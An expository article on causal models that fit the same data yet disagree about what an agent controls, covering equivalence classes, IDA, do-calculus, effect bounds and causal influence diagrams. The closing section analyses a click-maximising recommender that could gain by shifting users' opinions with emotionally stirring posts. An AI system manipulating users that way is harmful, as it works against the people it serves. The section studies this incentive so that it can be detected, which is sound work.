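# When observationally equivalent causal models disagree about what an agent can control

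## Causal models and why data can fit several of them

A causal model describes which quantities in a system influence which others, in enough detail to predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. Epidemiologists use such models to estimate a treatment's effects from the records of patients who happened to take it. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a control program. To choose well, it needs a causal model to predict what each action would change. But data often fit several causal models equally well. Two models can assign the same probability to all the recorded data and still predict different results from the same action.

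### A heating plant

Suppose a heating plant records the number on a panel (G), the water pressure (W), and the flow of hot water to a neighbouring building (H). Each is either low (0) or high (1), and each is high in half of the records. G agrees with W 90% of the time, and W agrees with H 90% of the time. G is independent of H given W, meaning that once the pressure is known, the number gives no further information about the flow. G and H therefore agree 82% of the time, because they agree when both match W (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both differ from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

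All of this is consistent with three accounts of what the number on the panel is. Each account corresponds to a causal graph, which is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from direct causes to their effects and never form a cycle.

- G→W→H. The number is a set point. Somebody dials it in, the pump follows, and the pressure drives the flow next door.
- G←W→H. The number is a reading. Pressure moves both the gauge and the flow.
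- G←W←H. The number is again a reading, but the neighbour's draw comes first: when the building opens its valves, a pump speeds up and the pressure rises.

To check the fit, take one combination, say a high number, high pressure and low flow. Its probability in each graph is a product with one factor per variable, the probability of that variable's value given its direct causes:

- G→W→H: P(G=1) × P(W=1 | G=1) × P(H=0 | W=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045
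- G←W→H: P(W=1) × P(G=1 | W=1) × P(H=0 | W=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045
- G←W←H: P(H=0) × P(W=1 | H=0) × P(G=1 | W=1) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045

The other seven combinations match as well. Of all eight, the two in which G, H and W agree have probability 0.405 each, the four in which exactly one of G and H differs from W have 0.045 each, and the two in which both differ from W have 0.005 each.

The equivalence of these graphs does not depend on the round numbers. Verma and Pearl (1990) work through the same graphs, with variables labelled a, b and c, in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, using Bayes' rule. P(G) × P(W | G) and P(W) × P(G | W) both equal P(G, W), so the probabilities that fill in the set-point graph also determine those that fill in the graph with W at the top, and vice versa. Applying the same step to W and H gives the remaining graph. Longer records would not distinguish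 the graphs, because they share the same underlying probabilities and do not merely match on a sample.

The records rule out the fourth way to point the two arrows, G→W←H, in which the number and the neighbour's draw each affect the pressure. With no arrow between G and H and no common cause, the two would be independent, like two coin flips, agreeing half the time and both being high in 25% of records. At the plant they agree 82% of the time and are both high in 41% of records. Changing how W responds to G and H can't explain the difference, because W is an effect of both.

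### Observing a value and setting it

The three remaining graphs give different predictions about what happens when somebody uses the panel. An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. Computing its effects requires a structural causal model: a causal graph with a function for each variable and a probability distribution over the unmodelled influences, or disturbances. For the set-point account, let G be a fair coin. W copies G unless a disturbance flips it, which happens with probability 0.1, and H copies W with a separate disturbance of the same probability. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) lays out the procedure. do(X=x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the distribution of the disturbances unchanged. One then evaluates the functions in causal order and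 adds up the probabilities.

Observing G=1 is different from setting G to 1, which is written do(G=1). An observer who reads a 1 keeps only the records in which G is 1, and the pressure is high in 90% of those records, whichever graph is true. Under do(G=1), somebody forces the number to 1 whatever state the plant is in. The pressure is then high 90% of the time if the number is a set point, but only 50% of the time if it is a reading.

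Park and Lee describe a clinic where the treatment with the higher observed recovery rate is the worse one to give. Its physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Younger patients recover more easily, and treatment 1 does a little harm. With the harm set at 0.1 on their scale, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. But if the physicians gave everybody treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if they gave everybody treatment 1. The ranking reverses because age influences both the treatment and the recovery. If an analyst doesn't have the patients' ages, age is a hidden common cause, meaning an unmeasured variable that influences two measured ones.

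A quantity is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every model that fits the data and the stated assumptions. From the plant's records, P(W=1 | G=1) is identifiable and P(W=1 | do(G=1)) is not. If we also assume that the number is a set point, the second becomes identifiable too, with a value of 0.9. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) defines identifiability relative to a "data regime", a stated way of collecting data, for the models that an artificial agent learns of its surroundings. A claim that a causal model "is identifiable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the data and the question.

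Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what one variable indicates about another, such as the recovery rate among people who take aspirin. Doing covers the results of interventions, such as the recovery rate if everybody were given aspirin. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether Alice's headache, which lasted without aspirin, would have gone if she had taken it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that questions about doing typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions typically concern events that have already happened. By the causal hierarchy theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates, answers at one level almost never settle the questions at the level above. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example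 from a randomised trial in which Alice receives a dose of 4 and scores 5 on a health scale, where the average at that dose is about 7.8. Two structural causal models share a graph and make the same predictions for the population at every dose, but they disagree about what Alice would have scored at dose 6. In one, a patient who falls short of the average at dose 4 falls equally short at dose 6, so she would have scored about 6.9. In the other, the shortfall becomes a surplus, and she would have scored about 12.6. No trial can decide between the two models, because nobody can give Alice both doses at once with all else equal.

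### From independences to graphs

The fourth graph failed because it implies an independence that the records do not show. Independences are the main information that observational data provide about causal structure, and a graphical rule called d-separation identifies every independence that a graph implies.

The rule applies to each path separately, and a path can follow arrows in either direction. A variable on a path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it, as W is in G→W←H. A path is open given a set of variables Z if no non-collider on it is in Z and every collider on it is in Z or has a descendant in Z. X and Y are d-separated by Z if no path between them is open. In the plant's three graphs W is a non-collider, so the path from G to H is open until W is fixed. In G→W←H the path starts closed, and fixing W opens it. For example, if the pressure is high and the number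 is low, the neighbour's draw becomes the likelier explanation. The fourth graph would therefore ordinarily imply two false things about the plant, that G and H are independent overall and that they are dependent given W.

Two assumptions connect d-separation to data. The Markov assumption is that if a set of variables d-separates two others in the graph, those two are independent in the data given that set. Faithfulness is the converse, that if two variables are independent in the data given some set, that set d-separates them in the graph. The Markov assumption is fairly safe as long as the graph leaves out no common cause. Faithfulness needs more justification, because the theorem behind d-separation guarantees only that variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one distribution the graph allows. They could still be independent in the distribution that produced the data.

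The plant can illustrate the risk. Suppose the graph G→W←H has an additional arrow from G to H, so that the number also influences the neighbour's draw. Suppose also that H agrees with G 82% of the time, and that the pressure is high with probability 0.988 when both are high, 0.5 when they differ and 0.012 when both are low. Up to rounding, this model reproduces every figure in the records, including the independence of G and H given W, although no set of variables in the graph d-separates them. They are independent given W only because the association from the new arrow cancels the one created by conditioning on W. Changing the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 when the number is high and the draw is low would remove this independence.

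Verma and Pearl set such cases aside because Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed that, under reasonable assumptions, exact cancellations have measure zero, so probabilities drawn at random would almost never produce one. This argument is good for systems whose parameters nobody chose, but weaker for regulated systems such as a heating plant. A well-tuned thermostat holds the indoor temperature steady in all weather, so indoor and outdoor temperature are independent in the data even though one influences the other. Near-cancellations are also a problem because they look the same as exact ones in a finite set of records. Still, without faithfulness, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables would fit any data, and independences would not rule out any graph.

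Under both assumptions, the causal graphs that fit the same data are those that imply the same conditional independences among their variables. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and all the graphs Markov equivalent to a given one form its equivalence class. Verma and Pearl's criterion is that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same adjacencies (the same pairs joined by an arrow, in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is unshielded if the two variables pointing into it are not adjacent. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) restates the theorem and also credits Frydenberg with it.

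Independences alone determine a graph's adjacencies and unshielded colliders. Two variables are adjacent exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. If A and B are both adjacent to C but not to each other, C is a collider between them exactly when no set that d-separates A from B contains C. Any other arrow can be reversed without changing the independences, as long as the reversal creates no cycle and neither adds nor removes an unshielded collider.

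Verma and Pearl turn the criterion into a procedure for recovering graphs from data. At the plant, the procedure links G to W and W to H, because nothing separates either pair, but it leaves G and H unlinked because W separates them. Since the separating set contains W, W is not a collider, and the procedure adds no arrowheads. The result is G–W–H with neither link directed, which represents an equivalence class of three graphs. Verma and Pearl reserve the term "genuine cause" for a variable that causes another in every model consistent with the data, and no variable at the plant qualifies. If G and H had instead been independent overall and dependent given W, the procedure would have returned only G→W←H, settling the direction of both arrows without any intervention.

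### Four kinds of equivalence

So far the evidence has been a table of passive records, and the competing graphs have contained only measured variables. Agents also encounter other kinds of evidence and other kinds of competing models, and the meaning of "equivalent" depends on both. In general, two models are observationally equivalent relative to some kind of data if they assign the same probabilities to everything in it.

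Two graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independences. If every variable is measured, Markov equivalent graphs can also produce exactly the same distributions, as the plant's three do. Verma and Pearl call such models "experimentally indistinguishable", which is misleading for a modern reader because their definition compares only the distributions of data that nobody has interfered with. An experiment that forces G to 1 would distinguish the set point from a reading.

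*Same observed distribution, with hidden common causes allowed.* Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, count two structures as equivalent under passive observation if they can produce the same distributions over the measured variables. With only two variables, A and B, this makes "A causes B", "something hidden causes both" and any mixture of the two equivalent. Knowing that A comes before B does not separate them, even though a known time order is enough to separate any two graphs without hidden variables. The plant's records therefore have more than three explanations. Suppose an outdoor thermostat that nobody logs sets both the panel number and the pump, and that each agrees with it about 94.7% of the time. The number and the pressure then agree 90% of the time, and if the pressure drives the flow as before,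 this model also reproduces the rest of the records. Some arrangements of hidden causes are ruled out, however. If one hidden cause affects G and W, a separate one affects W and H, and there are no arrows among G, W and H, then W is a collider again and G and H are independent, which contradicts the records.

For graphs with hidden common causes, Park and Lee's criterion for having the same independences adds a third condition, about colliders on certain longer paths. But when variables are hidden, graphs can have the same independences without allowing the same distributions. For example, a single hidden cause shared by three coins can make them always land alike, with heads half the time, but three hidden causes, each shared by one pair of coins, cannot. Neither structure implies any independence among the coins. Ansanelli and colleagues point out that passive observation is still enough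 to distinguish any two structures in which hidden causes are the only connections.

Two causal models can fit the same observations and the results of every intervention carried out so far, yet disagree about an intervention nobody has tried. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives a numerical example of two models with the same observed distribution. Setting the variable Z1 to 3 leaves the mean of Z2 at 0 in one model but moves it to 1.5 in the other. The models agree about every intervention on a third variable, Z3, so an experimenter who only manipulated Z3 would never find the difference.

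The plant behaves the same way. Suppose the staff's only intervention is to force the neighbour's valves open, written do(H=1). If the draw drives the pressure, the pressure is now high 90% of the time. In the other two graphs, the pressure and the number both stay at 50%. The experiment separates G←W←H from the other two graphs, but G→W→H and G←W→H remain equivalent, although they differ on what the panel does. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) gives a graphical test for whether interventions can distinguish such graphs (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of arrows without cycles). The test adds a node for each intervention, with an arrow to the variable it alters, and compares adjacencies and unshielded colliders as before. The added arrow into H makes H an unshielded collider in the two graphs where W→H, but not in the third.

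*Same history of observations and rewards.* An agent in operation usually has a log of its observations, actions and rewards rather than a set of experiments. If that log is the data regime in Kori and Russo's sense, two models are equivalent when they give the same probability to every history that could arise from the way the agent chooses its actions. The log records those actions but may not reveal their effects. For example, if an operator turns up a disconnected dial whenever they hear the pump speed up, the log will show high settings alongside high pressure. For the frequencies in a log to equal the effects of the actions, Kori and Russo require that every action have some chance of occurring in each state, and that the choice of action either be random or share no unmeasured cause with the outcome once the state is given. The operator breaks the second condition by responding to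 the sound of the pump. Rewards add information only about whatever they depend on. If the plant gives its agent one unit of reward for every hour in which the panel shows a 1, the reward repeats G, and an agent that only watches and collects rewards can run for years without recording anything that favours one of the three graphs over the others.

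## What an agent controls across a set of equivalent models

An agent controls Y through X if some intervention on X changes the probabilities of Y. The heating plant's three graphs differ in what the panel, the pressure and the neighbour's valves control. The table gives the probability that each remaining variable is high after an agent sets one variable to 1. Without intervention, every variable is high half the time, so an entry of 0.5 means no effect.

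| Intervention | G→W→H (set point) | G←W→H (reading) | G←W←H (reading, draw comes first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(G=1) | W 0.9, H 0.82 | W 0.5, H 0.5 | W 0.5, H 0.5 |
| do(W=1) | G 0.5, H 0.9 | G 0.9, H 0.9 | G 0.9, H 0.5 |
| do(H=1) | G 0.5, W 0.5 | G 0.5, W 0.5 | G 0.82, W 0.9 |

An intervention affects only variables downstream of it. If the number is a set point, it affects the flow through two links that each hold 90% of the time, so the flow matches the number with probability 0.82. If the number is a reading, no arrow leaves G, and forcing it changes only the display. An operator who wants more flow next door could use the panel in one of the three graphs and the pressure in two, but nothing on the operator's side works in all three.

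### Sorting effects by agreement

The usual summary of an equivalence class is its essential graph, also called a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph). It has an arrow only where every member of the class has that arrow, and a plain line where, as *Definite Non-Ancestral Relations and Structure Learning* (2021) notes, some members have the arrow in one direction and others have it in the opposite direction. The plant's essential graph is the undirected G–W–H that Verma and Pearl's procedure returned.

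*A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) classifies X as a definite cause of Y if a directed path runs from X to Y in every model in the equivalence class, a definite non-cause if no model has such a path, and a possible cause otherwise. For an agent that can set X, these categories correspond to variables it surely controls, surely does not control and possibly controls. But a definite cause can still fail to give control, because X might raise Y in some cases and lower it equally in others. Faithfulness rules this out in linear models with normally distributed disturbances, but not in general.

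X is a definite non-cause of Y exactly when the two are independent given the variables with arrows into X in the essential graph, so ruling out a cause takes a single independence test. Two variables connected by plain lines alone are always possible causes of each other. At the plant, every pair of variables is connected this way, so the sorting identifies no definite causes and no definite non-causes.

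Outside knowledge can change that. If the staff know that G→W, then W→H follows, because H→W would make W a collider. If they know only that the number is a reading, the direction between W and H remains undetermined. *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge* (2024) extends the same sorting to essential graphs with known arrows added.

### Acting on the pressure must change something

In every column of the table, do(W=1) moves at least one of G and H from 0.5 to 0.9. The sorting discards this fact because it treats each variable separately and does not record which effects occur together in the same graph. It puts both G and H in the "possible" category for an agent that sets W, which might wrongly suggest that acting on the pressure could be harmless.

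Sometimes equivalent models disagree about which of its neighbors a variable causes but agree that it causes something further downstream. Fang and colleagues use a textbook network of lung disease, in which plain lines join smoking to lung cancer and to bronchitis, and arrows lead from both diseases to shortness of breath. The diseases are not adjacent, so they cannot both point into smoking without creating an unshielded collider that the data exclude. Smoking therefore causes at least one of them in every graph, which makes it a definite cause of shortness of breath, even though no single directed path between the two appears in all the graphs. They call such a variable an implicit cause.

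The plant would have one too if it had an alarm that sounds whenever the number or the flow is high. Forcing the pressure high instead of low would raise the chance of an alarm from 0.55 to 0.95 in the set-point graph and in G←W←H, and from 0.19 to 0.99 in G←W→H. The agent would surely control the alarm without surely controlling either the number or the flow.

The three graphs so far leave out hidden common causes, but the conclusion about G and H still holds when these are allowed, given faithfulness and no selection bias. Claassen and Heskes (2012), in *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, prove that if two variables are dependent but become independent once a third is known, the third causes at least one of them, unless it affects which cases enter the data. Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*,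 restate a related result by Gregory Cooper that also gives the size of the effect. If W does not cause G, then W causes H, no hidden cause influences both W and H, and P(H=1 | do(W=1)) equals P(H=1 | W=1), which is 0.9.

The remaining case, in which W causes both, follows from d-separation. If W shared one hidden cause with G and another with H, it would be a collider on the path between them, and conditioning on it would make G and H dependent, which is inconsistent with the records. The same would happen if an arrow into W from G or H replaced either hidden cause. So at least one of G and H depends on W only through arrows that leave W. Under an intervention on W, that variable has the same frequencies as in the records, high 90% of the time under do(W=1) and 10% of the time under do(W=0).

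Both conditions matter. In the unfaithful model from the previous section (G→W←H plus G→H), acting on W changes neither G nor H.

Selection bias arises when the variables affect which cases enter the data. Suppose the number is a set point for the pressure, and the neighbour's flow is an unrelated coin flip. A data-cleaning script treats a mismatch between pressure and flow as a sensor fault, so it keeps 90% of the hours in which they agree and only 10% of those in which they differ. The remaining hours have exactly the same distribution as the plant's records, but forcing the pressure up has no effect on the number or the flow.

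Versteeg and colleagues show that when selection bias is possible, no pattern of independences among three variables can establish a causal relation, even if one of the three is known not to be an effect of the others. A fourth variable can help. Suppose the records also included the outdoor temperature, and it was independent of the number overall but dependent on it given the pressure. Another part of Claassen and Heskes' result would then imply that the pressure doesn't cause the number or the temperature, or influence selection, which would leave the flow as the only thing it could cause.

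### Estimating every possible effect

IDA, short for "intervention-calculus when the DAG is absent", estimates how large an effect would be in each graph of the class. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced it for linear systems with normally distributed variables, assuming faithfulness and no hidden common causes. To find the possible effects of X on Y:

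1. Estimate the essential graph from the data, using tests of conditional independence.
2. List the sets of variables that could be the direct causes, or parents, of X. Each set contains every variable with an arrow into X, plus some choice of the variables joined to X by a plain line. Discard a choice if it would make X a new unshielded collider.
3. For each parent set, regress Y on X and the parents, and take the coefficient of X as the effect. If Y itself is in the parent set, the effect is zero.
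4. Report all the effects obtained.

Adjusting for the parents of X removes the association that comes from shared causes but keeps the effects X has through later variables. Adjusting for every other variable would also remove part of X's effect. In an example from Maathuis and colleagues, a unit increase in X2 raises X1 and X3 by 0.8 each, and Y equals −X1 + 2·X2 − X3 plus noise. A regression of Y on all three variables gives X2 the largest coefficient, 2. But setting X2 one unit higher raises Y by only 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest effect of the three in size.

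The plant's variables are binary, so effects can be computed by averaging over the parents' values instead of by regression. For a parent set S that does not contain Y, P(Y | do(X=x)) is the sum over s of P(Y | X=x, S=s) × P(S=s). The possible parent sets of W are the empty set, {G} and {H}, because {G, H} would make W a collider. The empty set and {G} both give the flow, H, a probability of 0.9 under do(W=1) and 0.1 under do(W=0), so the effect of W on H is 0.8. If the parent set is {H}, the effect is 0. The same steps give the same two possible effects of W on the panel, G. The possible parent sets of G are the empty set and {W}, for which the effect of G on H is 0.64 and 0, respectively.

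Step 2 checks only the neighbours of X, which makes IDA practical for thousands of variables. Maathuis and colleagues prove that every set that passes this check is the parent set of X in at least one member of the class. The local method therefore finds the same distinct effects as a full enumeration, but it doesn't show how many graphs produce each one.

They rank variables by the smallest possible absolute value of the effect, which is a lower bound on the size of the true effect. At the plant, that bound is zero for every pair. They also note that listing the effects separately loses track of which ones come from the same graph. In the three graphs, the effects of W on G and H are (0, 0.8), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0), so W affects at least one of them in every graph.

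*Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extends the method to several interventions at once. Equivalent models can still disagree about the effect of combined actions. Forcing both the number and the flow high raises the pressure to 0.9 in G→W→H and in G←W←H, but leaves it at 0.5 in G←W→H.

#### A test on yeast

Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*, tested IDA against real interventions. They used IDA to predict which gene deletions would most affect which other genes, based on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 ordinary cultures. They then compared the predictions with measurements from 234 strains, each with one gene deleted, which covered about 1.25 million gene pairs. They counted a prediction as correct if the measured effect was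 in the largest 10%. Of IDA's top 50 predictions, 33 were correct, compared with 10 for Lasso and 8 for Elastic-net, two standard regression methods, and about 5 expected from random guessing. On simulated gene networks, IDA was at least as good as both regression methods, though its advantage was less consistent.

The yeast result is impressive for 63 passive measurements, but it is rather sensitive to what counts as a success, according to *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues, 2016), which one of IDA's inventors co-wrote. The paper proposes a stricter criterion, under which a deletion must push both the deleted gene and the responding gene outside the range seen in all other measurements. In a larger collection of 1,479 deletions, only about 0.1% of gene pairs met this criterion, whereas the earlier test was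 defined to count 10% of effects as targets.

Selection could also matter here. Versteeg and colleagues point out that the fittest cells soon dominate a culture, so measured gene activity mostly reflects the survivors. On this evidence, IDA is useful for choosing which experiments to run next, as its inventors recommend, but its estimate for any one pair is much less reliable.

### Graphs for systems with hidden common causes

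IDA assumes that every common cause is measured. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of methods for learning causal graphs, warns that when there are hidden common causes, a chain-shaped pattern of independences does not justify interpreting the fitted coefficients causally. For example, if an unlogged thermostat explains the plant's records, raising the number on the panel has no effect.

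An ancestral graph represents the causal structure among the observed variables when others are hidden. Without selection bias, an arrow A→B means that A causes B, perhaps indirectly, and that B does not cause A. A double-headed arrow, A↔B, means that neither causes the other and that they share a hidden cause. A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, summarises a Markov equivalence class of ancestral graphs, with a circle at each end of an edge where the graphs in the class differ. The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm estimates the PAG from independence tests.

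The plant's PAG has two edges, each with a circle at both ends. It represents the three original patterns and two more, G↔W→H and G←W↔H. The other four combinations of arrows would put two arrowheads at W, making it a collider.

An arrow in an ancestral graph does not by itself rule out a hidden common cause of the two variables it connects. In G→W→H, the number (G) and the pressure (W) could have a hidden common cause as well as the arrow between them. The pressure and the flow (H) could not, because the flow would then depend on the number even when the pressure is known. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, calls an arrow "visible" when the pattern of edges rules out a hidden common cause in this way, so W→H is visible and G→W is not.

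### Turning interventions into observations

Whether passive data determine an effect in a given graph is a question for do-calculus, a set of three rules that Judea Pearl introduced in 1995. The rules rewrite expressions that contain do(·), and an effect is identifiable if they can remove every do(·). Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, present them compactly by adding a node I with an arrow into X. I records whether X follows its usual causes or somebody sets it. In the simplest case, with no other variables observed or set, the rules are:

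- Ignore an observation of Z when predicting Y if Z and Y are d-separated.
- Replace do(X=x) with the observation X=x if I and Y are d-separated given X.
- Drop do(X=x) entirely if I and Y are d-separated without fixing anything.

In the set-point graph, the path from I to the pressure W is I→G→W. Conditioning on G blocks this path, so setting G=1 gives the same probability for W as observing G=1, and P(W=1 | do(G=1)) = P(W=1 | G=1) = 0.9. If G is a reading, the path is I→G←W, which is blocked unless we condition on the collider G. Setting G therefore doesn't change the probability of W, and P(W=1 | do(G=1)) = P(W=1) = 0.5.

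If the number influences the pressure and also shares a hidden cause with it, neither rule applies. The path I→G→W is open unless we condition on G, but conditioning on G opens a path through the hidden cause. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) proves that the three rules are enough to derive any effect that is identifiable from a known graph. Therefore, no method can identify the effect of the number in this graph. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) proves the same for effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of a treatment among older patients.

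These results assume a known graph, but an agent with passive data has at best a PAG. The agent could check every graph the PAG represents, but the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gave an algorithm that works on the PAG directly and covers every effect that adjustment alone can identify. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) completed this work with rules and an algorithm for effects within subgroups. If their algorithm fails to identify an effect, no other method can identify it from the same information. At the plant, the algorithm must fail for the effect of the number on the pressure, because the class contains models in which the answer is 0.9 and models in which it is 0.5.

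Chen and Mooij extend these results to data with selection bias. Their algorithm identifies an effect within the selected cases, which can differ from the effect overall. For example, forcing the pressure high leaves the flow high in 90% of the hours that the data-cleaning script keeps but in only 50% of all hours.

### Bounds when the effect is not identifiable

The data limit an effect even when they do not determine it. Suppose somebody forces the plant's number to 1 in every hour, and we know nothing about the causal structure. We can group the hours by what the number would have been without the intervention.

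In half of the hours, the number on the panel would have been 1 anyway. Forcing it to 1 changes nothing in those hours, and the recorded pressure was high in 90% of them, so they contribute 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the probability of high pressure. In the other half, the number would have been 0, so there is no record of how the pressure would have behaved with a 1. The pressure might have been high in none of those hours or in all of them, so they contribute between 0 and 0.5. P(W=1 | do(G=1)) therefore lies between 0.45 and 0.95.

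The general formula, due to Charles Manski and James Robins, is P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x). Bellot calls these the natural bounds. Two models that fit all of the plant's records can reach the lower and upper bounds. In both, a hidden coin flip normally determines the number, and the pressure follows the number as usual whenever the number matches the coin. If somebody forces the number to 1 when the coin shows 0, the pressure is always low in one model, which makes the probability of high pressure 0.45, and always high in the other, which makes it 0.95.

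The width of the interval is 1 − P(x), the share of cases in which the intervention would have changed something, and longer records do not shrink it. By the same reasoning, P(W=1 | do(G=0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55. The panel's effect on the pressure could therefore be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9. Without further assumptions, the records do not rule out that turning the number up would lower the pressure.

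Bellot derives bounds directly from the PAG and proves that, under faithfulness, they are at least as tight as the natural bounds. With just two dependent variables, the two sets of bounds coincide. With more variables, independences among them can narrow the PAG bounds, because they imply that some interventions are irrelevant to the outcome. One could instead compute bounds for each graph in the class and combine them. Many graphs are redundant for this purpose, but Bellot conjectures that the number still needed grows with the number of variables.

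An independence can tighten the bounds on the panel's effect on the flow. The natural bounds put P(H=1 | do(G=1)) between 0.41 and 0.91. Under faithfulness and without selection bias, the independence of G and H given W means that the number can affect the flow only through the pressure. If the number does influence the pressure, the link from pressure to flow has no hidden common cause, and P(H=1 | do(G=1)) equals 0.1 + 0.8 × P(W=1 | do(G=1)). Substituting the bounds 0.45 and 0.95 for P(W=1 | do(G=1)) gives 0.46 and 0.86. If the number does not influence the pressure, P(H=1 | do(G=1)) is 0.5, which is inside this interval, so the tighter bounds still allow for no effect.

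Two papers from 2026 build on these ideas. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* uses independences to estimate bounds more efficiently when there are hidden common causes. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* uses the complete identification algorithms where they succeed and bounds where they fail.

Reporting a separate interval for each probability loses the same information as sorting variables into definite and possible causes. With hidden common causes allowed, P(G=1 | do(W=1)) and P(H=1 | do(W=1)) can each lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.95, a range that includes 0.5, the value for no effect. But under faithfulness and without selection bias, at least one of the two probabilities is exactly 0.9. An agent that has to leave both the number and the flow undisturbed can therefore rule out acting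 on the pressure, even though it doesn't know which of them would change.

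## How incentive analysis depends on the direction of causes

An agent may be able to control a variable without having any reason to do so. Incentive analysis uses a causal graph to determine what an agent would gain by observing, responding to or changing each variable, given what it is rewarded for. Models with different arrows can therefore imply different incentives.

### Causal influence diagrams

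A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict how machine learning systems will behave when trained to maximise a given objective. Arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent knows when it chooses. All other arrows run from direct causes to effects, and none leaves a utility node.

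A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing the decision from the observed values. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility. Calculating with a diagram requires a function and an independent disturbance for every node except the decision. A policy then supplies the decision's function, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to a user, with these arrows:

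- original opinions → model of opinions → posts
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks

The system's decision is which posts to show a user, and its utility is the user's clicks. It has access only to a model of the user's opinions. Its designers want it to match the posts to the user's interests, but not to show polarising content that makes the user's clicks easier to predict.

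A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of functions and disturbances produces it. Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for each of four incentives in diagrams with one decision, and they prove every test sound and complete. If a test fails, no choice of functions produces the incentive (soundness), and if it succeeds, some choice does (completeness). A diagram alone can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that a particular system has it.

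### Four incentives and their tests

A variable X has *value of information* if the agent could reach a higher expected utility by seeing X before deciding. The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise a link from X to the decision would create a cycle. The test is to add this link and check whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate X from the utility nodes downstream of the decision. If they do, X has no value of information, because that utility is independent of X once the decision and the other observations are fixed, so the same decision is best whatever the value of X. In the recommender, the user's original opinions could have value of information, because they affect the clicks and the system's model of those opinions may be imperfect.

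An observation that fails this test is *nonrequisite*, and deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that observations which fail the test one by one are also irrelevant together, so some optimal policy ignores them all. If an agent has two thermometers and needs at least one of them, the test keeps both links, since each thermometer still carries information about the temperature when the other is known.

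The recommender has only one observation, and it passes, so the minimal reduction is the original diagram. In another example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, gender has no effect on grades, while race influences which school a student attends and the school influences the grade. The minimal reduction drops the link from gender to the prediction and keeps the one from high school.

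X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one case, with the policy held fixed. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. Without such a path, intervening on X doesn't change the requisite observations, so an optimal policy that uses only those observations doesn't respond to X. The recommender has a response incentive on the user's original opinions. The grade predictor can have one on race but not on gender. When it does, every optimal predictor would change some students' predicted grades if their race were different. In other systems a response incentive is desirable, for example on a shutdown button.

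A variable X has *value of control* if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by also choosing the function that determines X. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. Interventions act only downstream, so controlling X can affect utility either directly or by changing what the agent observes. Changing an observation does not help if an optimal policy does not use it. Every variable in the recommender passes this test, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change.

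An *instrumental control incentive* takes the agent's limits into account. In an introduction to this line of work, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive is present if changing the first copy changes the expected utility. In the formal definition, X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else follows from the actual decision. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, this substitution changes the expected utility for some d.

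X passes the test if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path runs from the decision to X, X has the same value under every d, and if no path runs from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In the recommender, the influenced opinions and the clicks both pass. If emotional users are easier to predict, the system could get more clicks by first showing posts that stir strong emotions.

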